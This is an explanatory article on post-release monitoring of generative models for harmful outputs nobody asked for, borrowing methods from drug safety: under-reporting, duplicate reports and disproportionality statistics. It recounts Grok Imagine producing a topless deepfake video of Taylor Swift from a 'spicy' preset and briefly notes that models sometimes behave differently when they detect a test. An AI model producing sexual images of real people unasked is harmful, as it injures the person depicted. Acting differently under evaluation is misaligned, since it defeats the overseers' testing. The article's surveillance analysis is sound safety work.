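# Detecting unrequested harmful outputs of deployed generative models through post-market surveillance

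## What unrequested harm is and why it is looked for after release

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's harms after its release. Drug regulators and manufacturers have relied on it since the 1960s, because clinical trials are too small to reveal a medicine's rarest side effects. Generative models, which produce text, images or video on request, raise a similar problem. They sometimes produce harmful output for people who asked for nothing harmful, but too rarely for developers to find most of it before release. However, a deployer, meaning the organisation that runs a model for users, can log every request and every output, whereas a drug company never sees most of the people who take its pills. Deployers can sensibly look to drug safety for methods, but some of those methods were designed to work around a lack of records that deployers do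 not face.

### Harmless request, harmful output

Two questions sort any exchange with a generator: whether the request was harmful, and whether the output was.

| | Harmless output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Ordinary use | Unrequested harm |
| Harmful request | Refusal or safe answer | Successful misuse |

Unrequested harm is harmful output that the user's request neither asked for nor implied. For example, a user might ask for a picture of a nurse at work and get pornography. The same picture would not count as unrequested harm if the user had repeatedly prompted the model to get it. The output can also harm someone other than the user, as when a fake nude harms the woman it depicts.

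Published figures often combine requested and unrequested harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 responses in a filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic. That rate includes responses to users who wanted such content and to users who did not, so it covers the whole right-hand column of the table.

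Some experimental evidence covers harmless requests separately. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on several collections of pictures, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe, and had each resulting model make 10,000 images. Across all prompts, most of them adversarial, the unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the unsafe share of the training data increased. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, it stayed at about 1% whatever the training data. That is about ten pictures per model, and automatic classifiers labelled the images. A classifier that mislabels 1% of harmless pictures as unsafe would give the same result for a model that never made an unsafe picture. The experiment therefore suggests that unrequested harm happens, but the 1% is a poor guide to its rate, and a worse one for commercial products that have their own filters.

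### The Grok Imagine case

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released an image and video generator called Grok Imagine. Jess Weatherbed described her first try at its video tool in The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and got more than 30 still images. She chose one of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top to turn into a video, selected "spicy" from four presets ("custom", "normal", "fun" and "spicy"), and confirmed her birth year. The resulting clip showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing topless in a thong.

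The typed sentence was harmless, but whether the whole request was harmless depends on the preset. BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* reported that Weatherbed said she had in no way asked for the clothes to come off and had only selected an option. It also quoted Clare McGlynn, a law professor, who spoke of content produced "without prompting". But The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* described "spicy" as a setting meant to add provocative elements, so someone who picks it has asked for something sexual, at least in a general way. The request for a birth year also hinted at what might come.

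Several facts support calling the nudity unrequested. The preset did not reliably produce it, and in some of Weatherbed's other clips Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes. Direct requests for nude pictures returned blank squares, and xAI's own policy banned pornographic likenesses of people. A user who knew this could reasonably have expected a suggestive video in which a real woman kept her clothes on. xAI built the preset, so the user also had no say in what "spicy" meant. Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) pointed out that this ambiguity is also a technical problem, since it may be hard to get the model to separate an adult's request for "spicy" material from a request for illegal material.

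It is probably most workable to count the preset as part of the request, with the meaning an ordinary user would give it. On that reading, Weatherbed requested a suggestive video but not a nude one of a real person, so the nudity was unrequested harm. Others will draw the line elsewhere, so it would help if analysts counted such cases separately and reported the total with and without them. The evidence is also limited. It comes from a journalist who was testing safeguards and had picked Swift because of earlier deepfakes of her, and BBC News could not independently verify the results.

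### What a clean test can and cannot rule out

The Grok failure was common enough that Weatherbed encountered it on her first attempt, and a handful of tests with that preset and a famous name would have exposed it. So few tests would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand outputs.

Unrequested harm is hard to find before release partly because of the choice of tests. Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses of the usual pre-release evaluations: they cover too few kinds of use, they rely on prompts written or selected to provoke failure, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. The second weakness matters most for unrequested harm, because a set of provocative prompts contains few harmless requests. Even a perfectly representative test would still be limited by the number of prompts it contains.

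If the true failure rate is p, the chance that a developer sees no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. When no failure is seen, statisticians conventionally rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for large n gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which medical writers have discussed since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

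With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A service that produces 100 million outputs a day could have a failure rate just under that bound and produce nearly 30,000 harmful outputs daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the developer cannot determine it from these tests. To lower the bound to one harmful output a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

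Drug trials face the same limit with much smaller numbers. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* gives a median of 1,708 patients for standard medicines approved between 2000 and 2010. If none of 1,708 patients has a particular side effect, it may still affect 1 patient in 569.

The rule of three also assumes that every failure in the sample is noticed, so its bound is too low when some are missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that the first thing to ask about any report of zero events is how thorough the detection was. For generators, the detector is usually a judge, an automatic classifier that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. If the judge catches only half the harmful outputs, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. An audit that looks for new kinds of misbehaviour needs more than a single instance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit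 would reliably surface a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 responses sampled after release, and some allowance for looking for several kinds at once, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the figure from the rule of three. At 100 million outputs a day, that rate corresponds to 2,860 harmful outputs a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from a small test to larger numbers of queries. Evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. It then fits a line to the ten highest scores derived from those probabilities and extends it to larger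 numbers of queries. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, those queries were attempts to extract instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so forecasting unrequested harm would require a sample of ordinary use, which does not exist for a new feature before launch.

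### Reports, exposure and the example of medicine

Doctors learned to monitor drugs after release because of thalidomide, a sedative and morning-sickness remedy that went on sale in Germany in 1956. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that it harmed 12,000 infants. In 1961 an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that 20% of births to women who had taken the drug during pregnancy involved malformations, compared with about 1.5% normally (*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). Ten countries founded an international monitoring programme under the World Health Organization in 1968.

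McBride's letter was in effect a spontaneous report: an account of a suspected harm that someone who noticed it sends in voluntarily, outside any planned study. Such reports are still the raw material of drug safety, and their number depends on three things at once:

**reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of use during which the harm could have occurred. The harm rate is the share of that use in which it did occur, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harm is recorded in a report. Suppose a generator makes 100 million outputs a day, one in a million is harmful, and users report one harmful output in a hundred. The deployer then receives one report a day. A competitor with a tenth of the traffic, ten times the harm rate and the same reporting probability also receives one report a day. If either count doubles next month, the cause may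 be a worse model, more users, or a newspaper article that prompted people to complain.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both make this point about public counts of AI incidents. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* uses the same quantities in a formal model for drugs, which assumes that no episode is reported twice and that every report describes a real event. Press coverage breaks the first assumption. For example, Weatherbed's single test entered the AI Incident Database, a public collection, through both The Verge and Ars Technica.

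An outsider who has one observed number and three unknowns has to guess. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* explains that even exposure is an estimate in medicine, mostly from sales data. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to rely on the number of "stars" that programmers had given to eight open-source projects. A deployer can remove one unknown by counting exposure from its logs, provided it counts the relevant outputs. Musk announced that Grok Imagine had made more than 34 million images in its first days, but the exposure that matters for Weatherbed's case is the number of "spicy" videos of real people, a much smaller figure that only xAI could compute.

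### How the parts of drug safety correspond

| Drug safety | Generative models |
|---|---|
| Drug | Model version together with the feature in use |
| Patient | User together with the request |
| Course of treatment | One output or one conversation |
| Adverse event | Harmful output |
| Sales data | Usage logs |

The analogy is weakest in the first row. A tablet keeps its composition for years, while a deployer can change a model's standing instructions or filters without changing the version number. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and its successor, though changes to those instructions made the comparison harder to interpret. An analyst therefore needs the date and settings, as well as the model's name, to identify the product in use.

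A patient is also a more stable unit for counting harm than a user who sends requests. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that language models give different answers to the same prompt and are sensitive to small changes in wording. One person can send the same harmless request a hundred times and receive a harmful output once. It is therefore more natural to calculate rates of harm per request than per person, although a deployer that counts only requests will miss cases where the same few people are harmed repeatedly.

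Harmful outputs are easier to attribute to a model than adverse events are to a drug. Some babies have malformations although their mothers never took thalidomide, so drug safety analysts must always ask whether the drug was the cause. Harmful outputs have no such background rate, because the deployer can see from the log that the model produced them. But an analyst who counts what happened to the user afterwards must again ask about the cause. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this problem in their case study of chatbots and self-harm by counting conversations in which the system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their method requires a judgement about what counts as harmful, which was never necessary with a missing limb.

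Logs also record only what happens within the deployer's service. Ong and colleagues give the example of AI tools that write up medical consultations, where an invented detail can pass from one clinical note into later ones until nobody can tell where the error came from.

### The state of monitoring practice

Deployers have no agreed procedure for detecting unrequested harm after release. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as being at an early stage. Its six categories of monitoring are functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Unrequested harm has no category of its own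 and would fall somewhere between functionality and human factors, while misuse comes under security.

Workshop participants criticized the main sources of evidence. One said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Another expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues add from the literature that usage analysis cannot definitively establish what a user intended, which is a problem for any definition that depends on what the user requested. All this is testimony and published opinion, so it is better evidence that no shared standard exists than of what any one company does in private.

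Legislation does not set a standard either. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on them after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, does not specify how to analyse the data.

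## Spontaneous reports of drug harms and what never reaches them

Drug regulators have an agreed procedure for finding harms after release, and it starts with spontaneous reports. They hold tens of millions of these reports in a common format and medical vocabulary. But doctors and patients report only a small share of the side effects they see, and that share varies with the drug, the harm and the year.

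### From suspicion to database

Suppose a woman starts taking a new drug for blood pressure, and three weeks later her kidneys begin to fail. No one will report this unless they suspect the drug. If they do, her doctor, a pharmacist or the woman herself can write to the country's drug safety centre. The centre reviews the report and sends it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of such reports.

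*Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes this reporting route and lists what a VigiBase report contains. Administrative fields give the year, the country and the type of reporter. Other fields cover the patient's age and sex, when the reaction began and ended, and its outcome. For each drug, the report gives the start and end dates, the condition it was meant to treat, and the role the reporter assigned it: suspected, interacting or concomitant (taken by the patient but not blamed by the reporter).

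Many reports also include a narrative, a prose account of what happened. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers rely on narratives for the patient's medical history, the order of events and the diagnostic tests. Because narratives contain private details, regulators leave them out of public downloads, and an outside researcher may have to file a freedom of information request to read them.

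In the United States, patients and doctors can write to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They can also complain to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on, according to CU Anschutz's *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, a university guide to the data. The FDA does not require proof that the product caused the event, according to the same guide. The woman's kidney failure could therefore enter the database twice, once from her and once from the company, without anyone having established that the drug caused it.

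### Coding the event

One doctor will write "acute renal failure" where another writes "kidneys stopped working". To count them together, coders translate both into the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international vocabulary with five levels, which *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* lists. The woman's case might be coded like this:

| MedDRA level | Example |
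|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Acute renal failure |
| Preferred term | Acute kidney injury |
| High level term | Renal failure and impairment |
| High level group term | Renal disorders (excluding nephropathies) |
| System organ class | Renal and urinary disorders |

Analysts mostly count preferred terms, each of which stands for a single medical concept. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found 24,537 such terms in use across four large databases. These fine distinctions can hide a cluster of similar cases. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that "acute kidney injury" and "subacute kidney injury" are separate preferred terms, so ten similar cases might be split six and four between them. MedDRA's maintainers therefore publish standardised queries, ready-made groups of related terms in a narrow and a broad version.

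Changes in coding habits can also look like trends in harm. In the Americas, the share of events in the FDA's drug database coded as medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.4% before 2015 to 5.1% afterwards. Panajotovikj and Mestres think people became more aware of the category and used it more often, and doubt that errors themselves became so much more common. A drug safety centre cannot easily check this, because it has only what the reporter wrote at the time. A deployer that adds a new category of harmful output can relabel its old logs if it has kept them.

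### VigiBase and the American databases

VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026 (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*). About 80% concern medicines and 20% vaccines (*VigiBase*, 2026). Roughly two in five arrived in the last five years, or more than 3 million a year.

For decades the FDA kept separate databases for different kinds of product. The best known were the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), for drugs and biological medicines, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which it runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, for about $37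 million a year. AEMS immediately replaced FAERS and two animal databases and began to display VAERS data. The FDA planned to add reports on medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May.

Fiscus, chief medical officer of an association of immunization managers, stresses in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that people filing reports still use the same VAERS website and follow the same requirements. Readers of the data will notice more change, since the public AEMS dashboard refreshes daily and the old systems published quarterly. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* called it unclear how the agency would check the credibility of reports published so fast. Fiscus expects more unfounded claims of vaccine injury, partly because the dashboard omits much of the narrative.

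Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*, downloaded the drug figures on launch day. The dashboard showed 32.8 million reports. Yearly intake had grown from 1.2 million in 2014 to a peak of 2.36 million in 2022, and stood at 2.08 million for 2025, though late arrivals will raise the 2025 figure. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted far fewer FAERS reports only ten weeks earlier:

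| Database | Reports at end of 2025 | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| VigiBase (global) | 42.4 million | 39.5 million |
| FAERS (US, drugs) | 26.3 million | 20.3 million |
| VAERS (US, vaccines) | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| JADER (Japan, drugs) | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |

New reports cannot explain the gap of 6.5 million, because fewer than 400,000 had arrived in 2026 by launch day. One likely reason is that Lakhan counted reports rather than cases, so a follow-up letter about the same patient could count again. More than half of FAERS is also in VigiBase, so adding the two databases together would count about 11 million reports twice.

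### Finding duplicates

Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre list several ways in which one case becomes two reports. A centre may fail to link a follow-up to the original report, or a doctor and a patient may both report the case. Cases described in medical journals are a particular problem, because many organisations screen the same journals and each files its own report.

Nobody can compare tens of millions of reports by eye, so the centre uses a program called vigiMatch to find likely duplicates. It considers only pairs of reports that share at least one drug and one broad class of reaction, and it scores each pair field by field. Agreement raises the score, and unusual agreement raises it more, so a shared rare drug adds more than shared paracetamol. Disagreement lowers the score, and a missing field leaves it unchanged. The program flags any pair whose total passes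 a threshold. The newest version also extracts dates from the narratives and measures how unusual a match is for the reporting country.

The new version is useful but still makes many errors. When a doctor examined 100 pairs of drug reports it had flagged, 54 were true duplicates, compared with 41 for the old version. For vaccines, the new version got 92 right. On sets of drug duplicates already known to regulators and to the centre, it found between 40% and 86%, while the old version found between 24% and 53%.

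Deduplication can also remove reports that aren't duplicates. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the old version flagged so many pairs that removing the suspected duplicates would have left 13,363 reports. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no true duplicates. The old version used worldwide frequencies, so it treated two reports sharing a drug that was common in that country as a striking coincidence. The new version would have removed only 286 reports.

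No one therefore knows the true share of duplicates. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* records that in December 2022 the centre's own screening marked 667,322 of 33.2 million VigiBase reports, or 2%, as suspected duplicates. Three years later, the matching rules of Panajotovikj and Mestres removed about 7% of reports from VigiBase and 23% from FAERS. A deployer can avoid most of this matching by giving every output an identifier and attaching it to any complaint made through the product, but it would still have to match screenshots and press stories by hand.

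### How much goes unreported

Measuring the reporting probability requires a count of harms that does not depend on anyone sending in a report. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that provided such a count. The studies used a wide variety of methods, in hospitals and in general practice, but all allowed the reviewers to compare the reactions found by intensive data collection with those that had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not reached such a system.

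The spread matters as much as the median. The middle half of the under-reporting rates ran from 82% to 98%, so the probability that a harm was reported ran from 18% down to 2%. An analyst with 100 reports would estimate about 560 harms at one end of that range and 5,000 at the other.

Serious reactions were more likely to be reported in some settings. In the general practice studies that made this comparison, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. Across 19 studies that each looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, it was 85%.

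Martin, Kapoor and colleagues (1998), in *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs*, show how researchers obtain such a count. The Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton used national prescription records to identify patients in England who had received any of ten new drugs. It sent their doctors a questionnaire asking what had happened to each patient, which events the doctor suspected were reactions to the drug, and which of those the doctor had reported to the regulator. The doctors described 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9%. The share depended on how serious the reaction was and whether the official product information already listed it:

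| Suspected reaction | Number | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, not yet listed | 81 | 26 | 32.1% |
| Serious, already listed | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Minor, already listed | 1,443 | 94 | 6.5% |

Most of the rest were minor and unlisted, or too vague to classify. The doctors were evidently selecting what to report, and this was sensible because regulators most need to hear about serious reactions that nobody has described before. But as a result, the reports overrepresented serious unlisted reactions, which made up 2.7% of the reactions that doctors suspected and 9.5% of those they reported.

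The 9% figure is probably too high. Doctors who return a questionnaire are likely to be at least as diligent about reporting as those who do not. The study also relies on the doctors' own accounts, and both counts omit reactions that no doctor suspected.

Deployers could copy this design easily, because no doctor would need to fill in a form. They could grade a random sample of logged outputs and check how many of the harmful ones led to a complaint. For a very rare harm, the sample would have to be enormous, and grading errors would greatly affect the result.

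The 94% figure is also old. About 70% of FAERS reports have arrived since 2012, after Hazell and Shakir's review. Hazell and Shakir also called for research on whether internet reporting and direct reporting by patients would help. The 94% figure remains good evidence that most harms go unreported, but it is not a suitable multiplier for a database in 2026.

### Why people do not report

Many doctors do not know what they are supposed to report. British product literature marks new drugs with an inverted black triangle, which means that doctors should report every suspected reaction, however minor. Martin and colleagues noted that few doctors knew what the symbol meant. Studies of under-reporting often find this kind of ignorance. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review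 which had found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting.

In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that campaigns to increase reporting fail because they ignore what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. A report to a distant database does little for that patient. He would make it easier to record reactions in the patient's electronic health record, where the next doctor will need them. If he is right, the best records come from work people already do, and a deployer's logs are an extreme case because users create them without any effort.

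Before patients can report a harm, they have to connect a symptom with a drug, often without medical training, and know that someone wants to hear about it. How often they report seems to depend heavily on the reporting system. Among reports where the type of reporter is known, consumers sent 53% of those in FAERS but only 7% of those in Japan's database. Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that the Japanese system relies mainly on health professionals to report.

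Manufacturers' legal duty to report harms does not guarantee complete or timely reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found the FDA let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result. Any rule requiring deployers to report their own models' harmful outputs would need some way to check the reports.

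### New drugs, news and lawsuits

Under-reporting varies over time, so analysts cannot reliably compare one year's reports with the next. Reports about a new drug may climb for about two years and then decline while patients go on taking it, a pattern called the Weber effect after the researcher who described it in the 1980s. Later analyses of American reports have often found no such peak, so it would be unwise to correct every drug's figures for it.

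There are good reasons to expect some decline in reporting as a drug ages, though. Martin and colleagues found that doctors reported 32% of serious reactions that the product information did not list and 11% of those it did. Regulators add a drug's known reactions to the list over time, and doctors may then report them less often. The percentages are based on only 26 and 7 reports, however, and the study compared different reactions at one time instead of following any one reaction over the years. Reporting rules can also reduce the number of reports for older drugs. FDA slides show that FAERS took in manufacturers' non-urgent reports of minor events only for newer products.

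This bias is useful because people report more when a drug is new and its risks are less well known. Cutroneo and colleagues cite an appraisal of signals from FAERS, which concluded that the database works well for detecting new risks in drugs that have been on the market for less than five years. They think the Weber effect is probably part of the reason.

The COVID-19 vaccination campaigns produced the largest surge of reports on record in VAERS. After deduplication, about 1.3 million reports, 58% of the total, mention a COVID-19 vaccine. All other vaccines together account for about 1 million since the system began in 1990. The surge had at least two causes. Hundreds of millions of doses raised exposure, and intense publicity probably made each adverse event more likely to be reported. The totals cannot show how much each cause contributed.

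The influence of lawsuits is easier to detect, because the databases record when the reporter was a lawyer. Lawyers file 2.5% of the FAERS reports whose type of reporter is known, a higher share than in VigiBase or the Japanese database. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared lawyers' reports from before 2015 with later ones and found that the share concerning tumours of the digestive system had risen by 4.9 percentage points in VigiBase and 3.4 in FAERS. They suggest that lawsuits over proton pump inhibitors, a common heartburn treatment, or over similar drugs may explain the rise. The complaints may be true, but when lawsuits prompt reports, their timing depends on the courts and is a poor guide to when the harm occurred.

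### Missing details

Many reports lack basic facts. Lakhan found that 38.5% of the drug reports in AEMS lack the patient's age. Only 5.8% of VigiBase reports include body weight, which affects the right dose of many drugs. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre scores the completeness of each VigiBase report on a scale where 1 is best, and the median score since 2015 is 0.35.

Even a completed field may contain nothing useful. In FAERS, the field for why the patient was taking the drug was filled in for 68% of reports before 2015 and 91% afterwards, but the share of entries that read "Product used for unknown indication" also rose, from 15.5% to 34%. If this second share counts only reports with the field filled in, the proportion of all reports with a real answer barely rose, from about 58% to 60%.

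Reviewers need detailed reports to rule out other explanations for a harm. If a woman with kidney failure also had diabetes and took a painkiller known to damage kidneys, a report that mentions neither makes the new drug seem a more likely cause than it is. For a generative model, the equivalent details are the full request, the settings, the model version and the output. A user's complaint may omit any of them, but the deployer can usually look them up.

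### What a database can show, and what it cannot

Spontaneous reports work best for harms that are rare, serious and usually caused by drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. Few people develop it for other reasons, so a handful of good reports about one drug is enough to raise suspicion of that drug. Reports can also reveal a pattern, such as a reaction that tends to begin in the second week or mostly affects patients who take a certain other drug.

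Even a striking pattern of reports may not reflect a real harm. Early analyses found a disproportionate number of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins to lower their cholesterol. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) recounts how an FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increase in risk. The reports had still served the purpose of a signal, which is to justify an investigation.

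For a generator, a single complaint with a genuine record of the exchange is enough to show that a harm is possible.

Reports cannot establish a rate for either kind of product. The FDA says so in its warnings about AEMS, and on the dashboard it also tells users not to compare products or follow changes in rates over time. Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other immune diseases, had the most reports in Lakhan's analysis, with 662,612. Lakhan cautions that such totals reflect how widely doctors prescribe a drug, how long it has been on sale and how people report. Dividing reports by sales gives at best a minimum harm rate, and only if every report is genuine and none is a duplicate.

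The absence of reports is weaker evidence still. Suppose each harm has a 6% chance of being reported, as Hazell and Shakir's median implies, and that people report independently of one another. The chance that n harms produce no report is then 0.94^n. It would take 49 harms to give the regulator a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, or 149 if the reporting probability were 2%. Analysts usually want at least three reports before they treat a drug and a reaction as a possible signal. With a 6% reporting probability, it would take just over 100 harms to give a 95% chance of at least three reports.

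## Disproportionality statistics

Drug regulators seldom know how many people have taken a drug, so they cannot turn a count of reports into a rate. They can instead look for disproportionality, where a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on other products. If kidney failure accounts for 3% of the reports on one drug and 0.5% of the reports on all others, that drug deserves a closer look, however many people take it.

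Deployers can apply the same arithmetic to user complaints if each complaint names a product and a harm. *openEBGM*, a free software package for one of the statistics below, works on any database where analysts want to know how often two items occur together.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company has received 100,000 complaints about its image generator. Version B accounts for 2,000 of them, of which 12 are about unrequested nudity. The other versions account for 98,000, of which 88 are about unrequested nudity. (All these figures are invented.)

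| | Unrequested nudity | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | a = 12 | b = 1,988 | 2,000 |
| Other versions | c = 88 | d = 97,912 | 98,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Nudity makes up 0.6% of the complaints about version B and 0.09% of the complaints about the rest.

Each of the four counts is the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting probability. Version B's nudity complaints and its other complaints come from the same body of use, so they share one exposure, which cancels when the analyst divides a by b. The exposure of the other versions cancels in c/d. If people report every harm equally often, which is a large assumption, this remains:

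**(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (B's nudity rate ÷ the others' nudity rate) ÷ (B's rate of other harms ÷ the others' rate of other harms)**

The analyst wants the first ratio on the right, but gets it only if the second equals 1, meaning that version B produces other harms about as often as the rest do. The analyst is using the other complaints to make a rough estimate of traffic. About 2% of them concern version B, so the analyst assumes that version B has about 2% of the traffic.

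Comparing a harm's share of complaints between versions can badly mislead, because the share also depends on how common other complaints are. Suppose engineers fix a fault with garbled lettering that caused half of version B's complaints. Nudity's share of complaints then doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%, although version B produces as much nudity as before. *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis* (Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura, 2025) describes the same problem with antibiotics. Some reports about antibiotics concern infections that too low a dose failed to control. These reports become rarer as the dose rises, so a side effect whose true incidence is constant makes up a growing share of the reports and can appear to depend on the dose.

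### PRR and ROR

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

**PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = 0.6% ÷ 0.09% = 6.7**

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the PRR on the British database of spontaneous reports. Their minimum criteria for a signal were three reports, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared of 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if version and harm were unrelated, in which case it would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. For version B it is 46. These criteria are still in common use, but they produce many signals. For 15 newly marketed drugs they produced 481, most of them for reactions that doctors already knew about.

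Definitions vary a little. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) instead compares the product's share of the reports about one harm with its share of the reports about everything else. For version B, that is 12% divided by 2%, or 6.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) comes out the same in either direction:

**ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = 6.7**

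*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual formula for its 95% confidence interval:

**exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]**

For version B, the square root is 0.31 and the interval runs from 3.7 to 12.3. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, because 1/12 is far larger than the other three fractions combined, so ten times as many complaints about other harms would hardly narrow the interval. Analysts usually treat a pair as a signal when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, though some require five.

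The PRR and the ROR are nearly equal when a harm is rare but diverge when it is common. If half the complaints about other versions concerned nudity, version B's PRR could not exceed 2, even if every complaint about version B concerned nudity, whereas its ROR would have no upper limit.

Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, also prefer the ROR because it comes from treating the database as data for a case-control study, with reports of one harm as cases and other reports as controls. The analyst then has to choose suitable controls, for example by leaving out reports of other harms that the product is likely to cause. They argue that the ROR, unlike the PRR, can estimate relative risk.

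This is right in principle, but it depends on controls that reflect exposure, and few databases can supply evidence that they do. Cutroneo and colleagues cite several comparisons of disproportionality with relative risks from trials and epidemiological studies, which found only weak to moderate correlations. They advise against reading an ROR as a risk, or using two RORs to decide which of two drugs is safer. For version B, an ROR of 6.7 is a reason to examine the 12 complaints, but it doesn't justify telling users that version B is 6.7 times as likely to undress someone.

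### Small counts and the information component

In 2005, analysts at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre could form more than 20 million drug-reaction pairs. *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* (Norén, 2005) reports that about 600,000 of these pairs had appeared on at least one report, and that the median count among them was two. A screening statistic therefore has to work mainly with very small counts.

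Suppose that version C, one of the other versions, has 50 complaints, and one is about nudity. If version and harm were unrelated, the expected count would be the version's total times the harm's total, divided by the grand total:

**E = 50 × 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05**

Version C's observed count is 20 times its expected count, so it looks far worse than version B, whose ratio is 6 (12 ÷ 2). Version C has a PRR of 20, a chi-squared of 4.1, and an ROR of 21 with an interval from 2.8 to about 150. With a single complaint, it meets every criterion except the minimum of three reports. Norén gives a similar example from drug safety, in which a new drug has two reports and one mentions a common reaction. The expected count is 0.07, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio excludes 1.

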